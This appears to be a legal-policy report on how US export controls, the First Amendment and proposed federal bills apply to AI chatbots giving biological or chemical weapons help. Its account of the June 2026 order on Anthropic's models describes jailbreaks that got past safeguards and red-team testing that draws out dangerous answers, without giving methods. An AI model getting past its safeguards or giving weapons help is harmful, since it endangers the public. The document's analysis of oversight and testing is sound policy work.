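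Section 744.6 also covers helping a lone attacker with a biological weapon, which the assistance clause in section 175 does not cover. The ITAR's rules on "defense services" are similar. CSET describes them as barring unauthorised help to a foreign person in developing, producing or using a military item. It is unsettled under both regimes whether an automated answer counts as a service performed by the company.

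### An American asking at home

The largest gap in export law is domestic use, which the law was not designed to control. If an American in Ohio asks a chatbot hosted in Virginia how to produce a listed pathogen, the answer is generally not an export, because it has not left the country or reached a foreign person. CSET lists wholly domestic activity without foreign persons among the things neither regime covers.

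The same unpublished answer about producing a listed pathogen would have a different status for each of these readers:

| Reader | Is it an export? | Does it need an EAR licence? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident in the United States | No | No |
| Canadian student in the United States | Yes, a deemed export to Canada | Often not, because Canada is in the Australia Group |
| South African student in the United States | Yes, a deemed export to South Africa | Probably |
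| Russian in Russia | Yes | Yes, and the government would probably refuse it |
| American travelling in Brazil | Yes, because the answer leaves the country | Depends on the destination and any exceptions |

Export licensing requirements do not closely match the danger a user poses. A developer needs no licence to answer an American who plans to poison a water supply, but might need one to answer a South African doctoral student working on a vaccine. If the American then passed the answer to someone abroad, the American would be an exporter, but the developer would not.

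Section 744.6 may narrow the gap. Bloomfield and colleagues read its ban on supporting biological weapons as covering work inside the United States too. The words "any country or destination worldwide" support their reading, as does a separate rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security applies the EAR to weapons-related activities of US persons "wherever located". The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces these powers to the Export Control Reform Act, which directed the president to control US persons' activities connected with such weapons. CSET's list of limits suggests the opposite reading, and a defendant would also argue that an export statute is an odd place for a purely domestic weapons offence. Even on the broader reading, section 744.6 would apply only to a company that knew about the weapons work, so export law does not cover a model's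 help to an American user whose conversation nobody read.

### Foreign experts and safety testing

These rules can also obstruct people trying to make models safer. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how testers draw out dangerous biological answers, record how easily the safeguards failed, and share the results so that colleagues can fix the safeguards. Many of the best biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European. If an American tester in Washington sends results containing controlled information to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the message is a deemed export to the United Kingdom.

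Getting a licence can take a month or more, and competition pushes developers to finish evaluations within weeks. Developers can delay the release, use only American testers, or take the legal risk of testing without a licence. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for CBRN risks without individual licences. Testers also have reason to worry about section 744.6, since getting a model to describe a weapon could look like helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues say that good-faith testing should not count as assistance. BIS seems very unlikely to disagree, but it has not confirmed this.

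The problem is more serious under the ITAR than the EAR. Britain and Canada belong to the Australia Group, so much of the biological information their testers handle needs no EAR licence. A separate exception covers some work with foreign governments on biodefence and counterproliferation, and both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years. There are no comparable exceptions for information about militarised agents. A similar issue arises when a developer's foreign staff use an unreleased model without its safeguards, though Just Security notes that universities and defence contractors already manage this with access controls, logs and training.

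Bloomfield and colleagues want agencies to issue guidance and protect genuine testing, but they also see some benefit in the threat of liability. A company that could pay a penalty for every controlled answer it sends abroad has a reason to test its model for such answers. That incentive works only if the company can legally employ the people best able to do the testing.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

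Until June 2026, export controls on AI mostly covered chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended them to model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including by deemed export. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries the report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter.

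The document was an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS require one company to get a licence for something that other companies may export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter did not explain what that risk was.

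Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that this jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, nobody could release a new one.

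David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a very different account from Anthropic's. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised that with it.

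On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown reports that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Access returned on 1 July.

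Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the jailbreak report to Amazon's researchers and claims that the filter blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic made these apparently voluntary promises after the government had shown that it could take the company's best products off the market within hours.

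### Objections to the order

Critics' best legal argument is that using a model over the internet is not an export of the model. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud computing industry has long relied on. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

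Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might eventually give away what the weights contain. A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But people can also reverse-engineer object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. Even so, Anthropic was not sending users abroad the model in any form.

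Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the order applied to Canadians and Norwegians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying these provisions to every foreign person, though Commerce could argue that an adversary might obtain access through a friendly country. The letter also did not identify any controlled item for which the models were technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might also have been able to invoke the exclusion for published software, but that seems doubtful because customers could use Fable but could not download it and pass it on.

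In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026). His statement explains BIS's usual practice with these letters, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires when a letter relies on that section.

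Others doubted that the order made sense even if it was lawful. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, pointed out that nothing in it stopped an American from forwarding answers to a foreigner. R Street also objected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court, and called the letter the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order of 2 June had disclaimed. That is a fair description of what happened, but the disclaimer does not help Anthropic much legally, because it limits only one section of Trump's order and leaves older export powers alone.

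Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case ended without a ruling on any of these objections.

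### Using the same power against biological weapons

Anthropic's and Sacks's accounts of the June order both concern hacking, and the letter cited military intelligence. Biological weapons were not a reported reason for the order, so the episode is not evidence that the government found Fable 5 dangerous in biology, or that it would react the same way if it did.

It does show how quickly the government could act. If CAISI, the federal testing centre, found that a new chatbot would walk a beginner through producing a listed pathogen, it could pass the result to BIS, which is also in the Commerce Department, and BIS could send a letter within a day. When asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses them.

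Such a letter would have a better legal basis than the one Anthropic received. Section 744.4 has its own is-informed power, which BIS can use when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for chemical or biological weapons "anywhere in the world". That wording would support a worldwide order, which a rule about military intelligence in a few countries did not. BIS could also define what it was restricting. Rozenshtein suggests that individual outputs may count as technology when they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Identifying that item takes some work for hacking tools, but pathogens and precursors are already on the list. BIS could require a licence to send foreign users technology for producing them. Because this order would restrict answers, which plainly reach the user, it would avoid the dispute about whether access to a model is an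 export.

Section 744.6 also lets BIS tell a US person that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for a chemical or biological weapon. Since this power applies to activities, BIS would not have to show that anything was exported. BIS used it in October 2022 to restrict Americans' work with Chinese chip factories. Applying it to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them harmless, would go far beyond controlling work at particular factories.

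Whichever rule BIS chose, the power has serious limits as a safeguard against weapons assistance. A developer has no duty until it receives a letter, so one whose models nobody has tested can carry on. The power also protects Americans from misuse by other Americans only by accident. Fable 5 became unavailable in Ohio because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving every American, including one planning an attack. BIS also can't use a letter to recall copies of an open-weight model.

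The government has also not published a standard for sending these letters. Hoefer describes two options: restricting a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot already get, which is close to uplift, or restricting any model with a sensitive capability. The first requires difficult comparisons with every rival product, while the second is easier to administer and would cover almost every frontier model. Hoefer concedes that there is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is stronger for pathogens, where a single mistake could be irreversible, than it was for the software flaws in the Amazon report.

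Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no proportionate remedies. A faulty biology filter might justify suspending answers about virology for a week, but an order that withdraws the whole model also needlessly takes it away from programmers and accountants. Kessler seemed content with the present arrangement. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

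The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since regulated remote access to chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that would supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists further changes to the rules on where companies may ship chips and who may make them. These controls cover hardware and computing power, and do not change how export rules treat a chatbot's answer.

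### The arrested novice and the user abroad

The arrested novice was in the United States when the chatbot helped. If the novice is an American citizen, there was no export, and the company's failed filters are irrelevant under either regime. Section 744.6 might have applied if a reviewer had seen the conversation and realised its purpose, but nobody had.

The company may have broken the law if the same novice is a foreign national. If the novice is a South African student, and the chatbot explained how to get past an unpublished difficulty in producing a listed toxin, the company probably made a deemed export without a licence. Any violation was complete when the answer appeared on the screen, so it doesn't matter that the police arrived before anyone was hurt. BIS would not have to prove that the company knew the student's nationality or plans, but it would have to show that the answer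 contained controlled technology that was not already published. The company would have the stronger argument on that last point if the chatbot had mostly taught basic laboratory skills.

Export controls were designed to cover recipients abroad. An answer sent from a US server to a laptop in another country is a transmission out of the United States, and on Just Security's reasoning the developer is the exporter. If the answer contained technology for producing a listed pathogen and the user was in a country outside the Australia Group, the developer probably needed a licence and did not have one. It would have needed authorisation to send technical data about a military nerve agent to a user in almost any country.

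The case becomes harder if the user was in Canada and the information concerned a listed pathogen with no military modification. The EAR might then require no licence unless the company knew about the weapon. The company can also mistake a foreign user for a domestic one, or the reverse. A user in Iran who connects through a server in New Jersey appears to be in the United States. Under strict liability, this disguise is not a complete defence, though an agency would probably consider it when deciding on a penalty. The agency would first have to learn about the conversation. Unless the company reports it or investigators abroad recover the user's laptop, the only record may be in the company's logs.

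## Free speech limits on banning dangerous instructions

Most of what a chatbot gives a would-be weapon-maker is text, so a law that forbids the answer restricts speech, and the First Amendment limits such laws. It also limits damages awards for published material, because a court that orders a publisher to pay is using government power. Because the First Amendment restricts only government, Anthropic and OpenAI can train their models to refuse any question they like, and no user has a constitutional right to an answer from them.

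A law that restricts speech because of its subject normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest, so lawyers would argue about tailoring, particularly whether the law also silences virologists and toxicology teachers. A few categories of speech, including incitement and speech that forms part of a crime, get no protection. Dangerous information is not one of them, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) the Supreme Court refused to create new categories simply by weighing the value of speech against its harm.

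### Incitement and instruction

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to film a rally where he talked about taking revenge on the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

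Weapons assistance would rarely meet the *Brandenburg* test. Making a pathogen takes weeks or months, so the crime is not imminent, and a chatbot that corrects a laboratory procedure is not urging anyone to act. If *Brandenburg* governed instructions, the government could ban hardly any of them. But the case was about speech meant to persuade, and a novice who asks how to make a nerve agent has already decided to make one.

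The leading case on instructions is the Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). In 1993 James Perry murdered an eight-year-old boy, the boy's mother and the boy's nurse. The boy's father, who wanted the child's trust fund, had hired him. Perry had never killed anyone before. He followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, according to *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026). The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

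The trial judge dismissed the suit on free speech grounds, but the appeals court reinstated it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, the appeals court thought that *Brandenburg* protects abstract teaching about the need for violence but not preparing people to commit it. Paladin later settled for an undisclosed sum.

A chatbot that helps a novice over several weeks goes further than *Hit Man* did, because it responds to one reader's mistakes. But *Rice* is seriously limited as a precedent because Paladin had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended the book to train professional murderers. Oxford University Press's student summary, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, calls that concession surprising, and no AI developer would repeat it. The appeals court also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw, or even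 knew, that someone could misuse its information. A system card that predicts some misuse would therefore not put a developer in Paladin's position.

### Expert advice to terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives the government more power to restrict speech, but only when the speech helps certain recipients. A human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. The United States had designated the party a foreign terrorist organisation, and federal law bans giving such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content, and applied a demanding standard. He found that the government met that standard, partly because peaceful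 help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate.

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching a foreign terrorist group how to petition the United Nations, so Congress can surely ban teaching the same group to make nerve agents. However, the ruling covers only help that someone gives in coordination with a foreign terrorist group or under its direction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. Helping a lone novice in the United States who has no foreign connections falls well outside the ruling.

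### Stopping publication in advance

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before anyone hears it. In a rare exception, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. He acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but feared that wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because the Atomic Energy Act authorised his order.

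*Progressive* is weak precedent because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on whether the judge was right. It would be weaker still for biology, where Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act.

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. A trial court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate way to challenge decisions in court. McHugh describes Bernstein as having won, but the victory carries little weight as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed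 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court held that the government can regulate that function under intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption passed.

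These cases would matter if the Commerce Department required a licence for a model's answers about pathogens. Developers would argue that the department was licensing speech and therefore had to provide clear criteria, quick decisions and judicial review. The June 2026 letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came with no published standard, leaving the kind of broad discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* panel.

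### Whether a model's output is speech, and whose

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major case about words generated by a model rather than written by a person. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

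Conway left the question open. In July 2025, as Rinkerman notes, she refused to let the company appeal immediately, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

No court appears to have settled the question since. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided two days before *Garcia*, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation rules, including the First Amendment's protections for publishers, to a false ChatGPT statement about a radio host, but she did not discuss whether the statement was speech. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds. He reasoned that a personalised feed for minors mirrors the user's own interests and is not the platform's speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state could try the same argument on chatbots, since they respond to what users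 type, but it fits them less well because they compose sentences rather than arrange other people's posts.

Courts may answer the question in other cases. A federal judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead in April 2026, but Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he decided only that it need not wait for a similar state case. In the Florida State University shooting suit, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not seem to have ruled on that request or on OpenAI's free speech defence.

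The best argument for protecting a chatbot's output relies on the constitutional rights of its users, since the chatbot has none. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article (Dobson Santiago, 2026), relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The recipients won even though the senders included foreign governments, whose own rights were doubtful. On this view, it does not matter whether a model means anything by its words, as long as a person can read and use them.

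FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also warns that if AI output had no free speech protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. It adds that output can reflect the expressive choices of both the chatbot's developers and its users.

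On the opposing side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the *Garcia* court that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to work no human created. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* also considers a rule based on copyright, which would protect output only when a person had contributed something expressive to it.

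The argument that a chatbot's output is its developer's own speech works poorly for weapons assistance. A company whose biology filter failed would have to argue that an answer it had built a system to prevent was its own message. The argument that readers have a right to receive the output is stronger, and courts will probably protect most chatbot output on that basis, because otherwise a state could ban answers about abortion or vaccines. But that would not make weapons assistance immune. A human chemist who knowingly coached a poisoner could be punished, and a chatbot's developer should not get more protection than the chemist.

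AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that if output is protected speech, most injury claims will fail unless they meet the test for incitement. This is too broad for claims of intentional help, because the *Rice* court allowed such a claim without requiring incitement. The prediction is more plausible for negligence claims, where the developer did not intend to help anyone commit a crime.

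### Downloaded weights, DNA sequences and readers abroad

The home user's model is a file of numbers, called weights. Developers could cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*, but those cases concerned source code, which programmers read to learn from, and hardly anyone reads weights that way. A more recent case also weakens the developers' position. Defense Distributed published code for 3D-printed guns, New Jersey ordered it to stop making the code available in the state, and the company sued. In February 2026 an appeals court ruled against the company. McHugh reports that the court rejected "blanket protection" for code but left open whether some gun code is protected, because the company had not shown enough about its own files.

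A developer of open weights would need to show how researchers use them to exchange ideas. Even if the developer showed this, a court could follow *Junger* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what the model can do.

A law against publishing a DNA sequence, such as one generated by a biological model, would raise a serious free speech problem, even though the sequence might mean nothing to most readers. The Supreme Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), and scientists publish sequences to inform one another. Requiring DNA suppliers to check an order before making the physical molecule would raise a much smaller free speech problem.

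The argument based on the reader's rights mostly fails when the user is a foreigner abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning probably applies to foreign individuals abroad. The US developer could still assert its own right to speak, but that claim is weaker. Restrictions on answers to foreigners overseas are therefore easier to defend constitutionally than restrictions on the same answers to Americans at home, where export law leaves its largest gap.

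### A ban on knowing assistance

A ban on knowingly helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon is the safest of the three kinds of law under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to punish speech that is part of a crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading the ban to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist a particular unlawful act. *Rice* supports holding people liable for giving detailed instructions with the same kind of purpose. The federal offence of teaching weapons-making already requires either intent or knowledge of a particular recipient's plan.

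A statute that requires only knowledge is somewhat more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that requires purpose, because *Rice* left open whether knowledge would be enough in every case. A statute should survive if it requires that the helper knew of the particular user's plan and gave substantial help with it. It would not cover a virologist who answers a stranger's question without knowing of such a plan.

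The ban is constitutional because it requires a mental state that most developers don't have. In the case of the arrested novice, for example, nobody at the company had read the conversation. A legislature could extend the ban to reckless developers. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to punish threats, but it contrasted threats with incitement, which requires more. Nobody knows whether the Court would apply the recklessness standard or the stricter one to instructions.

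A ban that required no proof of mental state would be much riskier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that sellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. A developer cannot inspect every answer before its model gives it, so it would have a similar reason to block all biology questions.

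### A duty to build safeguards

A duty to build a tested safeguard against weapons assistance would cover the novice's chatbot, but its constitutional status is less certain. A state would defend it as a rule about product design, citing the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia* between defects in the app and the ideas it expressed. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Dobson Santiago defends the distinction but concedes that it is fragile. Unlike a lawnmower without a blade guard, a chatbot may be defective because of what it writes.

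Goldman's criticism is strong against a mandatory biology filter, since nobody can define the filter without naming the subject it blocks. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would need good evidence that models provide dangerous help. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm. Lawyers for a developer would argue that the small and conflicting uplift trials likewise do not prove harm. The state could answer that a pandemic is far worse than any harm from a video game, and that it cannot ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter.

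A state could also draft the law to block less speech. The duty might cover only detailed help that the user could not easily find elsewhere, and the law might allow verified researchers to use a less restricted model. Anthropic's separate access programme for biomedical organisations is evidence that giving researchers this access is feasible. Beginners with an innocent interest would still lose some answers.

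Duties that do not depend on the topic of speech are easier to defend against free speech challenges. A legislature can require a developer to protect its model weights from theft, keep its promised safeguards running or maintain the ability to suspend accounts. These rules mainly govern conduct and affect speech only indirectly. A requirement to test a model for weapons assistance before release also mainly governs conduct, unless the law forbids the release because of what the model wrote in the test.

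### Compelled publication of risk assessments

The First Amendment also limits laws that compel people to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to compelled statements.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring |
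| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, with no undue burden |

Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under *Zauderer*, but they have become less willing to apply it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report on how they moderate topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that California could require the companies to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to "opine" on harmful content. The court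 applied strict scrutiny even though those reports would go to the state in confidence.

The frontier acts contain both kinds of requirement. A release date or a list of supported languages is plainly factual. A framework describes the company's own policy, though the state chooses the topics. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it resembles the children's risk reports. California would reply that the company is describing tests of its own product, and that opposing biological weapons is not controversial. But Sokhansanj and Arnold describe rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate in which scientific disagreement alone made a disclosure controversial, and specialists also disagree about uplift. SB 53 is easier to defend than those warnings in one respect, because a company can report that it found no serious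 risk.

The acts' ban on false statements is least open to a free speech challenge when a company is selling something, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The ban would be harder to enforce against an executive who played down catastrophic risk in a newspaper essay.

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 on free speech grounds. The closest case is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He thought it probably compels only commercial speech, according to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He still applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might win later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It has also sued Colorado,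 arguing that the state's AI law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses (Insurance Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law*, 2026).

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three frontier acts. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has joined a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there would read it. A narrow ruling might distinguish training data from risk assessments and leave SB 53 unaffected.

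Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to make developers disclose facts rather than judgements. For weapons assistance, a state could require a developer to report which tests it ran, how the model scored, whether the model's safeguards were on, and who checked the results. A court would be more likely to uphold this requirement than a duty to assess catastrophic risk. The state could still let companies withhold details that would help an attacker.

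## Proposals for binding duties on frontier developers, and federal preemption

Several proposals would give the government powers that it now has only through export controls, if at all. Some would let an official keep a dangerous model off the market, and others would require developers to have an outside party judge their weapons safeguards. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

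### What the House draft would require

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules on frontier models closely follow the three state acts. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and it keeps the 10^26 computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold.

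The main addition is a stronger audit. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre. The auditor would check whether the company had followed the law and, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), judge whether its framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk. Under Illinois law, auditors will check only whether a company kept its promises, so a company that never promised a biology filter could pass the Illinois audit and do badly in the federal one.

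The consequences of a bad result are less clear. The auditor would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the US attorney general. It would have to refer them if a catastrophe seemed imminent. But a weak framework may not itself be a violation. If it isn't, an auditor could call a company's biology filter inadequate and the company could carry on without paying a fine.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office adds that auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Few firms would take the work without that protection, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But an immune auditor that approves a useless filter mainly risks losing its licence, so its incentive to be careful depends largely on how readily CAISI revokes licences.

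The draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day separately. A company whose promised filter was missing for six weeks could owe $42 million. Under SB 53, the penalty for the same lapse is uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the draft with the state laws, points out that the daily rule could also help developers, because it seems to cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day.

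No official could block a release in advance under this draft. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, but only on the basis of a violation.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among five original cosponsors. The bill is narrower than the June draft, which the two never introduced in full. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft. It keeps the audits, incident reports and duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), though its wording may differ from the June draft's. The House does not appear to have voted on it.

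### Proposals to block a model

Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger proposal. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that it would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

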